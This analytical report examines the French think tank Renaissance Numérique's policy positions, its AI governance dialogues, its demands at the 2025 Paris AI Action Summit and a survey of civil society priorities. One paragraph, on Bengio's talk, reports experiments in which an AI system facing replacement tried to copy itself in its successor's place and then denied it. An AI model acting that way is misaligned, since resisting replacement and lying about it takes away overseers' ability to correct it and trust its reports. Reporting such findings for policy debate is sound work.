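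Across these texts, the think tank gives platforms, regulators and courts fairly distinct jobs. Platforms should offer reporting tools that work, remove clearly illegal content and help associations reach people with counter-speech. Regulators should check moderation systems and adapt their demands to each service. Courts should punish people who post illegal messages, sometimes with citizenship courses, and companies should not replace judges in deciding what is legal. Isaac and colleagues acknowledge that courts cannot assess the constant flow of comments quickly enough, so platforms will make most of the decisions whatever the law says about judges.

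The DSA deals with this by regulating how platforms decide what to remove. They must give reasons for removals, let users appeal and act on reports in good time, with no 24-hour deadline. This is close to what Renaissance Numérique wanted. However, the Act keeps a size threshold, and its heaviest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The CNCDH also shares the think tank's interest in educating users. One of its opinions, published by Vie publique, the French government's public information site, covers better digital training and encouraging users to fight online hate.

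### Disinformation

On 28 May 2025 Renaissance Numérique responded to the European Commission's consultation on a "democracy shield", a plan to protect elections and public debate from disinformation and foreign interference. Renaissance Numérique lists the response in its annual report for 2025 but does not describe its arguments there.

In Renaissance Numérique's 2017 note, Isaac and colleagues ask news organisations to track how rumours spread online and to work with researchers and digital companies against disinformation. In its 2024 annual report, Le Goff calls the manipulation of information a growing worry, and in the same sentence complains of rushed regulation that creates as many problems as it solves. The complaint suggests some caution about new legal duties, but it isn't a position on the democracy shield.

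The annual report has much more on the ideas of Paul Charon, who spoke at the think tank's annual evening in June 2025. Charon heads work on influence and intelligence at IRSEM, a French military research institute. He analyses disinformation as a serial story with three levels. The first is the events, which a manipulator can invent. The second is how the story arranges them, with its heroes, causes and emotions. The third is the narrator, since a manipulator can impersonate a credible source or use many voices to fake a consensus.

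Charon suggests three tests to separate disinformation from a legitimate point of view: whether people can verify the facts, whether the sources are transparent, and whether the author means to deceive. He also says that manipulated information need not be false. If so, the first test will miss some of the cleverest cases, and much depends on proving intent, which is hard from a post alone. Renaissance Numérique invited Charon and published an interview with him in September 2025, but did not present his definition as its own.

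### Minors online and age verification

French law has long prohibited making pornography accessible to minors, and since 2020 sites have not been able to comply simply by having users click a button to declare themselves adults. Many sites ignored this. Justine Atlan, the head of e-Enfance and treasurer of Renaissance Numérique, had co-led a working group on the problem. In an April 2025 interview in Renaissance Numérique's annual report, she cites a 2023 Arcom study that found that more than half of boys aged 12 and 13, and nearly a third of girls the same age, visited adult sites in an average month.

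Atlan says the working group found that the sites resisted because they did not want to lose part of their audience, and that they also cited visitors' privacy as a reason. She accepts that checking identity documents can be too intrusive, because they show a name and address when the site only needs to know whether someone is over 18. She says promising techniques can establish this without revealing who the person is.

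A law of May 2024 lets Arcom order internet providers to block a site that does not comply, without first going to court. Arcom can also fine the site up to 150,000 euros or 2% of turnover, and twice that for repeat offenders. Atlan presents these powers as a way to make blocking easier after years of court proceedings that had not blocked any sites. According to a later update to the interview, several sites have since introduced checks or restricted access from France.

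Blocking without a prior ruling is close to what the think tank opposed in 2015 and in the debate on the Avia law. The two positions can be reconciled, at least partly, because Arcom can test whether a pornographic site checks ages, whereas deciding whether a joke is illegal hate speech takes context and judgment. Renaissance Numérique has not explicitly made this distinction, and Atlan gave her own view in the interview. The latest annual report contains no findings from the think tank's 2026 working group on minors online.

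### The 2025 report on AI literacy

AI literacy means the knowledge and skills needed to understand, use and judge AI systems. Renaissance Numérique's *Developing AI literacy for an inclusive and empowering society* (2025) concentrates on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Because people can use it by typing ordinary sentences, it may help those who find other software difficult. But users still need to recognise mistakes, bias and manipulation, and to avoid depending on it too much. The report contrasts the economic pressure to adopt AI quickly with the slower work of learning to judge it. It also warns against technology owners' strategies to maximise adoption, even though the association's members include Google, Microsoft and Meta.

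The working group held 26 hearings and made 11 proposals. Four are principles for decision-makers: avoid generalisations about technology, insist on rigorous evaluation, separate real uses from promised ones, and treat literacy as evolving. Two others are to teach more about digital technology and AI in schools and to support those who develop and run training. The remaining five are more concrete.

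| Proposal | What it would involve | What the published summary leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| National conference on education and training | A working group under France's AI and digital council would prepare the ground | The date, the budget and what would follow |
| Shared skills framework | One national guide to what people should learn, with a grid to assess whether training reduces inequality | Who would have to use it |
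| Redistributive funding for vocational training | Part of the money invested in AI would pay for including everyone | The share, and who would pay it |
| Support for parents | Help for families in dealing with children's digital lives | How many families, and at what cost |
| Local digital helpers | Libraries, community centres and public service centres would keep people on hand to help | How many helpers, and who would fund them |

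The report's main figure is that nearly 16 million French people have poor access to digital technology or a poor command of it. This is a reason to keep the local helpers who already assist such people. The figure is less informative about AI literacy, since someone may be comfortable online and still trust everything a chatbot writes.

Some evidence also supports helping parents. According to Ministère des Solidarités (2025), Samuel Comblez of e-Enfance, who co-wrote the report, told a government conference in September 2025 that many families talk about school and sport but hardly discuss digital life. He encouraged adults to look at the violent or unsuitable content children come across to understand it better. His account comes from his experience working with families, and a survey would be stronger evidence.

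Comblez's charity advises families, and two other authors run La Mednum, a cooperative of organisations that provide local digital help. Their knowledge is useful, but they also stand to benefit from funding for this kind of work. The redistributive proposal, by contrast, could take money from the think tank's largest members, though no rate or payer has been specified yet.

The summary gives no costs for the proposals, and neither it nor the annual report mentions a government commitment to any of them. In June 2025 the education ministry published a framework for using AI in schools, but that was four months before the report. On 24 December 2025 Renaissance Numérique contributed to a consultation on the 2026 priorities of the AI and digital council, the body it wants to oversee preparations for the conference.

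The AI Act's literacy duty, which has applied since February 2025, is much narrower than the report's proposals. Companies and public bodies that provide or use AI systems must take measures to give their staff, and others who operate the systems for them, sufficient AI literacy. The duty does not cover pupils, parents or most of the public, so only the proposal on vocational training overlaps with it substantially.

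The Commission's digital omnibus of November 2025 would remove organisations' general legal duty to train their own people and instead require the Commission and member states to encourage them to do so. If that change takes effect, France will need something like the shared skills framework more.

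## What did it seek at the Paris AI Action Summit, and what came of it?

In April 2024, ten months before the Paris summit, Renaissance Numérique launched the AI Dialogues, three closed seminars, each a day long, on the global governance of AI. It wanted experts to talk off the record and draw up recommendations for the summit, which it called the "AI Safety Summit" (Renaissance Numérique, 2024), the name the British had used for theirs at Bletchley Park. The French organisers chose "Action" instead of "Safety" and widened the agenda to public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance.

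The first Dialogue, in Geneva on 26 April, covered general choices about governance. *AI Dialogue #1* (Lenoir and Marel, 2024) lists three topics: the strengths and weaknesses of centralised international governance, voluntary versus binding rules, and how general regulation fits with rules for particular sectors. The second, in Brussels on 27 June, examined where governance takes place and who gets a say in it. The third, in Paris on 10 October, covered how citizens and civil society could take part.

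Renaissance Numérique has variously put the number of experts in the series at nearly 40, more than 40 and more than 60. Its final report thanks 41 people. The attendance lists for the three days add up to 60 if staff and repeat attendances are included, which probably explains the highest figure. Eight of the 41 worked for Google, Microsoft, Kaspersky or the French company Docaposte. Access Now, a digital rights group, and AI Forensics, which investigates the algorithms of large platforms, sent one person each. Both are listed only for the last session, in Renaissance Numérique's *AI Dialogue #3* (2024). Many academics took part, but companies were much better represented than campaigners.

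On 24 January 2025, Lucas, the general manager, went to the Élysée to discuss preparations for the summit. Renaissance Numérique lists the visit in its annual report but does not say what he asked for or heard. The summit was 17 days away, which was late to change much. According to the organisers' account in IEU Monitoring (2025), five working groups with more than 700 participants had been meeting since the previous summer.

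### When civil society has influence

Renaissance Numérique published *AI Governance*, the last product of the Dialogues, on 6 February 2025. *AI Governance* defines civil society as NGOs, advocacy groups, social movements, trade unions and individuals who operate independently of the state and the private sector. The think tank fits this definition awkwardly because companies are its largest group of members.

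The report's main argument is that civil society's influence on a public decision depends on timing. A decision usually goes through five stages: setting the agenda, drafting, validation, implementation and review. Civil society has most influence at the start, when it can hold events, publish joint statements and get the press interested, and at the end, when it can investigate how a rule works and publicise its failures. When an institution validates the text, NGOs can do little more than meet members of parliament one at a time, because they usually have no vote.

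An investigation of TikTok shows how the review stage can work. In November 2023 AI Forensics and Amnesty International published a report on how TikTok's recommendations might affect teenagers' health. In February 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against the company under the Digital Services Act. The report is the kind of evidence a regulator can use, though the timing doesn't prove that it led to the proceedings.

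The U-shaped curve that illustrates the argument comes from Bertrand de La Chapelle, who then ran the Internet & Jurisdiction Policy Network. Renaissance Numérique's *The sites & actors of AI Governance* (2024), the note on the Brussels session, presents the curve as a general trend, and nobody measured influence at each stage. The curve also varies with the institution. In technical standards bodies, some NGOs can vote on the text, but insiders may decide the agenda in private.

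If the curve is right, the time to influence the Paris summit was mid-2024, when its working groups were starting. The think tank published its demands on 5 February 2025, five days before the opening, when governments were close to approving a final statement. The timing weakened the campaign but did not make it pointless, because the think tank asked for changes "during and especially after the summit".

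### Obstacles and demands

The report describes several obstacles to participation. Most countries belong to none of the seven main international AI initiatives outside the UN, and the gap is widest in Africa, Latin America, and Asia and the Pacific. A Stanford University database lists 130 non-commercial organisations working on safe or responsible AI, but few of them represent people in those regions.

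NGOs also lack time and skills. They need lawyers, engineers and people who can talk to the press, and consultation questionnaires can run to dozens of pages. Standards work may require weekly meetings for long periods, and one participant in the Dialogues said that getting invited depends on knowing someone inside, such as the chair of the working group. The report cites the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which found only three organisations representing civil society on the committee that writes European standards for the AI Act. The three represent consumers, trade unions and environmental groups.

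Funders tend to pay for specific projects, so NGOs struggle to cover basic running costs. The money they do receive also causes problems. Google, Microsoft and IBM are among the most common funders in the Stanford database, and governments that give money may try to control how NGOs use it.

Finally, the report warns that institutions may consult people only for show, which can give a decision "a varnish of democracy". No law requires them to adopt what they hear, and they rarely explain what they did with it.

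The think tank made three demands in response:

- **Open selection.** Institutions should publish how they choose members of expert groups and admit organisations beyond the best-known ones.
- **A duty to respond.** They should report back on how they used contributions from civil society.
- **Funding.** Dedicated funds should help NGOs take part, and working groups should budget for their inclusion.

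Under the second demand, summit participants would only "encourage" clear mechanisms for feedback, although its heading uses the word "impose". The third doesn't specify an amount of money or who would pay it. The first would help outsiders most, but it includes no test of independence from companies, even though corporate funding is a concern in the report.

Renaissance Numérique's *Global AI governance* (2025) put the demands in an opinion piece with more than 40 signatories, rising to more than 80 by 14 February. The signatories included the heads of AlgorithmWatch and Wikimedia France, the AI researcher Gary Marcus, and a founder of PauseIA, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. The list shows nobody from Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta, TikTok or Snapchat, so the think tank's biggest members did not visibly back the campaign.

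### Long-term risk

The report is weaker on long-term risk. Under a heading about "the threat of longtermism", it describes American technology entrepreneurs' interest in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out impartially how to do the most good. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in the movement, later promoted longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The report says that organisations funded by Silicon Valley billionaires lobby for this agenda around the world. It argues that focusing on speculative risks diverts attention from documented harms, such as discrimination and monopoly, and that this suits people whom AI does not harm today.

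The report counts 21 longtermist or effective altruist organisations in the Stanford database, only about one in seven of those listed, and 17 of the 21 have offices in the United States or Britain. It is reasonable to ask who pays for advocacy, but the report does not show that these organisations' work took money or attention from anyone else's. It also claims that longtermism gives "little consideration" to short-term issues, but MacAskill calls the long-term future a key moral priority, which leaves room for other priorities.

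Many people who work on catastrophic risk also expect the danger soon. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, fears avoidable catastrophes "within the next few years" and wants governments to prepare for AI incidents that threaten national security and public safety. She was commenting for the think tank's later survey, *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025), not replying to the report. But if she is right about the timing, governments can justify acting on these risks without a special theory about distant generations. Discrimination cases and crisis planning would still compete for regulators' limited staff.

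On 7 February, Lucas took part in a public discussion with Yannick Bardie of the think tank Institut Sapiens on whether AI is an existential threat. According to Renaissance Numérique (2025), his short answer was "Yes and no, but mostly no". The discussion also covered employment, general AI, the environment and the conditions of "click workers", who do low-paid online tasks such as labelling data. Renaissance Numérique's written accounts do not include his reasons for considering a catastrophe unlikely, so they offer little to weigh against Whittlestone's view.

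On 11 February, the second day of the summit, Renaissance Numérique gave a platform to several people who held that view.

### Two events in one day

The morning session, at the law firm Racine, was an official side event about civil society. Its partners were The Future Society, which works on AI governance, Wikimedia France, the Avaaz Foundation, Connected by Data, Digihumanism and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. Caroline Jeanmaire of The Future Society presented the results of a consultation of more than 11,000 citizens and 200 expert organisations. Renaissance Numérique summed up the results as "constructive vigilance". According to its *Global AI Governance*, no earlier AI summit had consulted so widely.

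Sarah Andrew of Avaaz then described cases in which AI had harmed people. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI explained how evaluating risk management could hold large AI companies to account, and Zakariyau Yusuf of the Tech Governance Project spoke about African organisations. After Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique presented the three demands, participants proposed ideas for a civil society "wish list". The think tank promised to publish the list and send it to the press and the organisers of the next summit. Its annual report lists no separate document of that name, but the proposals became the basis of the survey.

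Renaissance Numérique organised the invitation-only evening event on AI evaluation with Microsoft and the think tank Impact AI, although it named only Impact AI as a partner in its first write-up. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of deep learning, presented the International AI Safety Report, which he had led. The report summarises the scientific literature on what advanced AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them, without making recommendations. It sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society.

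In *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety*, Van de Blankevoort (2025) reports that Bengio described experiments in which an AI system read that a new version would replace it, tried to copy itself in the new version's place and then denied it. Future systems might do this undetected. He said companies were investing too little in safety because they were competing on capabilities, and that liability or legal threats could change their incentives.

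A panel then discussed what AI could learn from other risky industries, especially genome editing. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft pointed out that the European Union tests genome editing under one general regime, while the United States uses rules for specific cases. She argued that AI needs more scientific agreement across borders. Rebecca Finlay of Partnership on AI recalled the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists discussed the risks of recombinant DNA. She wanted international scientific institutions with clear ways of reaching a consensus.

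The lesson from aviation was mostly about institutions, with Crampton citing the International Civil Aviation Organization as one model for cooperation. Renaissance Numérique had also listed nuclear energy as a theme, but the summary includes no lesson from it. The summary does include a lesson from medicines, which companies test both before and after they go on sale. Such testing requires enough competent independent testers, and Crampton said she could count the established AI testing companies on one or two hands.

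Bengio and Crampton disagreed on the central question of incentives. Crampton argued that companies have a commercial reason to behave well, because customers must trust their products. Bengio thought competition was pushing them the other way. The comparison with medicines supports Bengio, since a regulator can keep an unsafe drug off the market. The panel discussed who would test AI systems, but the summary includes nothing on who could block one that failed.

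The other two speakers described work that depends on cooperation. Denise Wong, of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, said the network of such institutes was only beginning to agree on what "testing" means. Audrey Plonk of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, presented a common framework for companies to report on their risks and incidents. It will work only if companies agree to use it.

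The panel included no campaigning NGO, which was an odd choice on the day the think tank asked for civil society to have a permanent seat. The Brussels note had itself grouped Partnership on AI with bodies that coordinate industry leaders.

### The survey of 44 organisations

At the morning session, 61 participants submitted proposals through an online polling tool. The organisers condensed these into 15 priorities and then, to make voting easier, into ten. From 15 to 25 February, Renaissance Numérique and The Future Society asked civil society organisations to rank the ten, and 44 responded (the publication's title rounds this down to 40). Each priority's score is the average across all respondents, with ten points for a first place, nine for a second, and so on.

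| Rank | Option | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Legally binding "red lines" against certain high-risk or uncontrollable AI systems | 7.25 |
| 2 | Independent audits of general-purpose AI, with checks on safety commitments and penalties | 6.52 |
| 3 | Crisis management and rapid response to urgent risks | 5.98 |
| 4 | Protection for whistleblowers | 5.27 |
| 5 | A strong role for civil society, including from the Global South | 4.73 |
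| 6 | Support for the network of AI safety and security institutes | 4.36 |
| 7 | Regular independent scientific reports on AI risks and effects | 4.21 |
| 8 | Large "AI for Good" projects in health, climate and education | 3.77 |
| 9 | Sustainability, equity and labour protections in AI governance | 3.57 |
| 10 | Regular high-level AI summits | 3.16 |

Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and cannot represent all of civil society. The respondents also selected themselves. The survey went out through civil society networks and professional channels, so groups close to the two organisers may well have been more likely to answer. Answers were anonymous, and respondents identified themselves as civil society organisations, think tanks or academic institutions.

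An average rank measures priority, but the publication treats a high score as a sign of consensus. The red lines would score about 7.25 if everyone placed them third or fourth, but also if seven in ten respondents placed them first and the rest placed them last, which would be a deep disagreement. Only the spread of the rankings could show which case is closer to the truth.

The scores also add up to 48.82, but they would add up to 55 (10 + 9 + 8 and so on down to 1) if every organisation had ranked all ten options. Some rankings were therefore probably incomplete, which fits the publication's explanation that a score of zero would mean nobody had ranked an option. The total would be about the same if every respondent had left out their bottom three choices, or if six of the 44 had ranked only their favourite. The order at the top probably describes these respondents accurately enough, but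 the small gaps near the bottom mean little.

The top result fits poorly with the report's doubts about long-term risk. As examples of red lines, Jeanmaire and colleagues cite an earlier statement by scientists calling for bans on AI systems that copy themselves, seek power or help develop weapons of mass destruction. Crisis response came third, while sustainability, equity and labour protections came ninth. But the winning option also refers to human rights, so someone worried about police surveillance and someone worried about losing control of AI could both have put it first.

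Civil society's own role ranked only fifth, although it was the subject of the whole campaign. The organisations apparently cared more about binding rules than about their place in the discussion, and they cared least about holding more summits.

### The summit's answer

The summit's final text, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), mentions civil society among the participants from more than 100 countries. It supports inclusive dialogue on AI governance, but includes no rule for selecting participants, no duty to respond to them and no fund to help them attend. About 60 countries endorsed it, but the United States and Britain did not. The summit came closest to meeting the third demand by launching Current AI, a foundation for public-interest AI, but funding public-interest projects is different from paying NGOs to sit on expert groups.

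The organisers could reasonably reply that they had been open. Their steering committee included civil society, and Le Goff, the think tank's president, attended the official gathering at the Grand Palais. France's Economic, Social and Environmental Council (CESE), an official advisory assembly, also adopted an opinion in January by 99 votes to 10. CESE's *Pour une IA au service de l'intérêt général* (2025) presents the opinion as civil society's contribution to the summit. But having an official body speak for civil society tends to support the think tank's point about selection, since independent groups may not have chosen it to represent them.

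Outside accounts suggest that access to the venue mattered less than what the leaders wanted to discuss. Euronews (2025) reported investments including 20 billion euros from the Canadian firm Brookfield and 30 to 50 billion from the United Arab Emirates for a data centre campus. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by a Washington think tank, describes industry and investors showing off their innovations while everyone else seemed to attend a separate, lively summit. Many civil society groups that had welcomed the Bletchley Park meeting were extremely disappointed with the Paris declaration, mainly because leaders played down the risks of the most advanced AI. Meeting Renaissance Numérique's three demands would not have satisfied these groups, because the demands were about procedure and the groups objected to the substance.

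On 12 February, Galissaire and a board member joined about 30 other civil society experts to discuss how they could work together better. In May, Bouverot, the summit's special envoy, discussed the summit's outcome at one of the *Rencontres OFF*. The think tank therefore had a chance to be heard after the summit, but this was not the public feedback it had asked institutions to give everyone.

The next summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, three months later than Jeanmaire and colleagues had expected when they addressed their recommendations to it. Seven working groups prepared the discussions, and the Indian NGO IT for Change took part in three consultations organised by the groups' chairs. Sequera Buzarquis writes in *AI Impact Summit 2026* that her organisation, TEDIC, attended with support from an Indian university and its research centre. Both organisations were able to participate,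 but these arrangements fall well short of general rules on selection and funding.

The New Delhi declaration was supported by 88 countries, according to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, compared with 61 for the Paris text. CyberPeace's *India’s Technological Conscience in the Wake of AI Impact Summit, 2026* reports that Switzerland will host the next summit and that the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, wants it to focus on international law and good governance. That focus would suit both the demand for a duty to respond and the survey's call for binding red lines. By the think tank's argument about timing, the time to press for both is while the Swiss are still setting the agenda.
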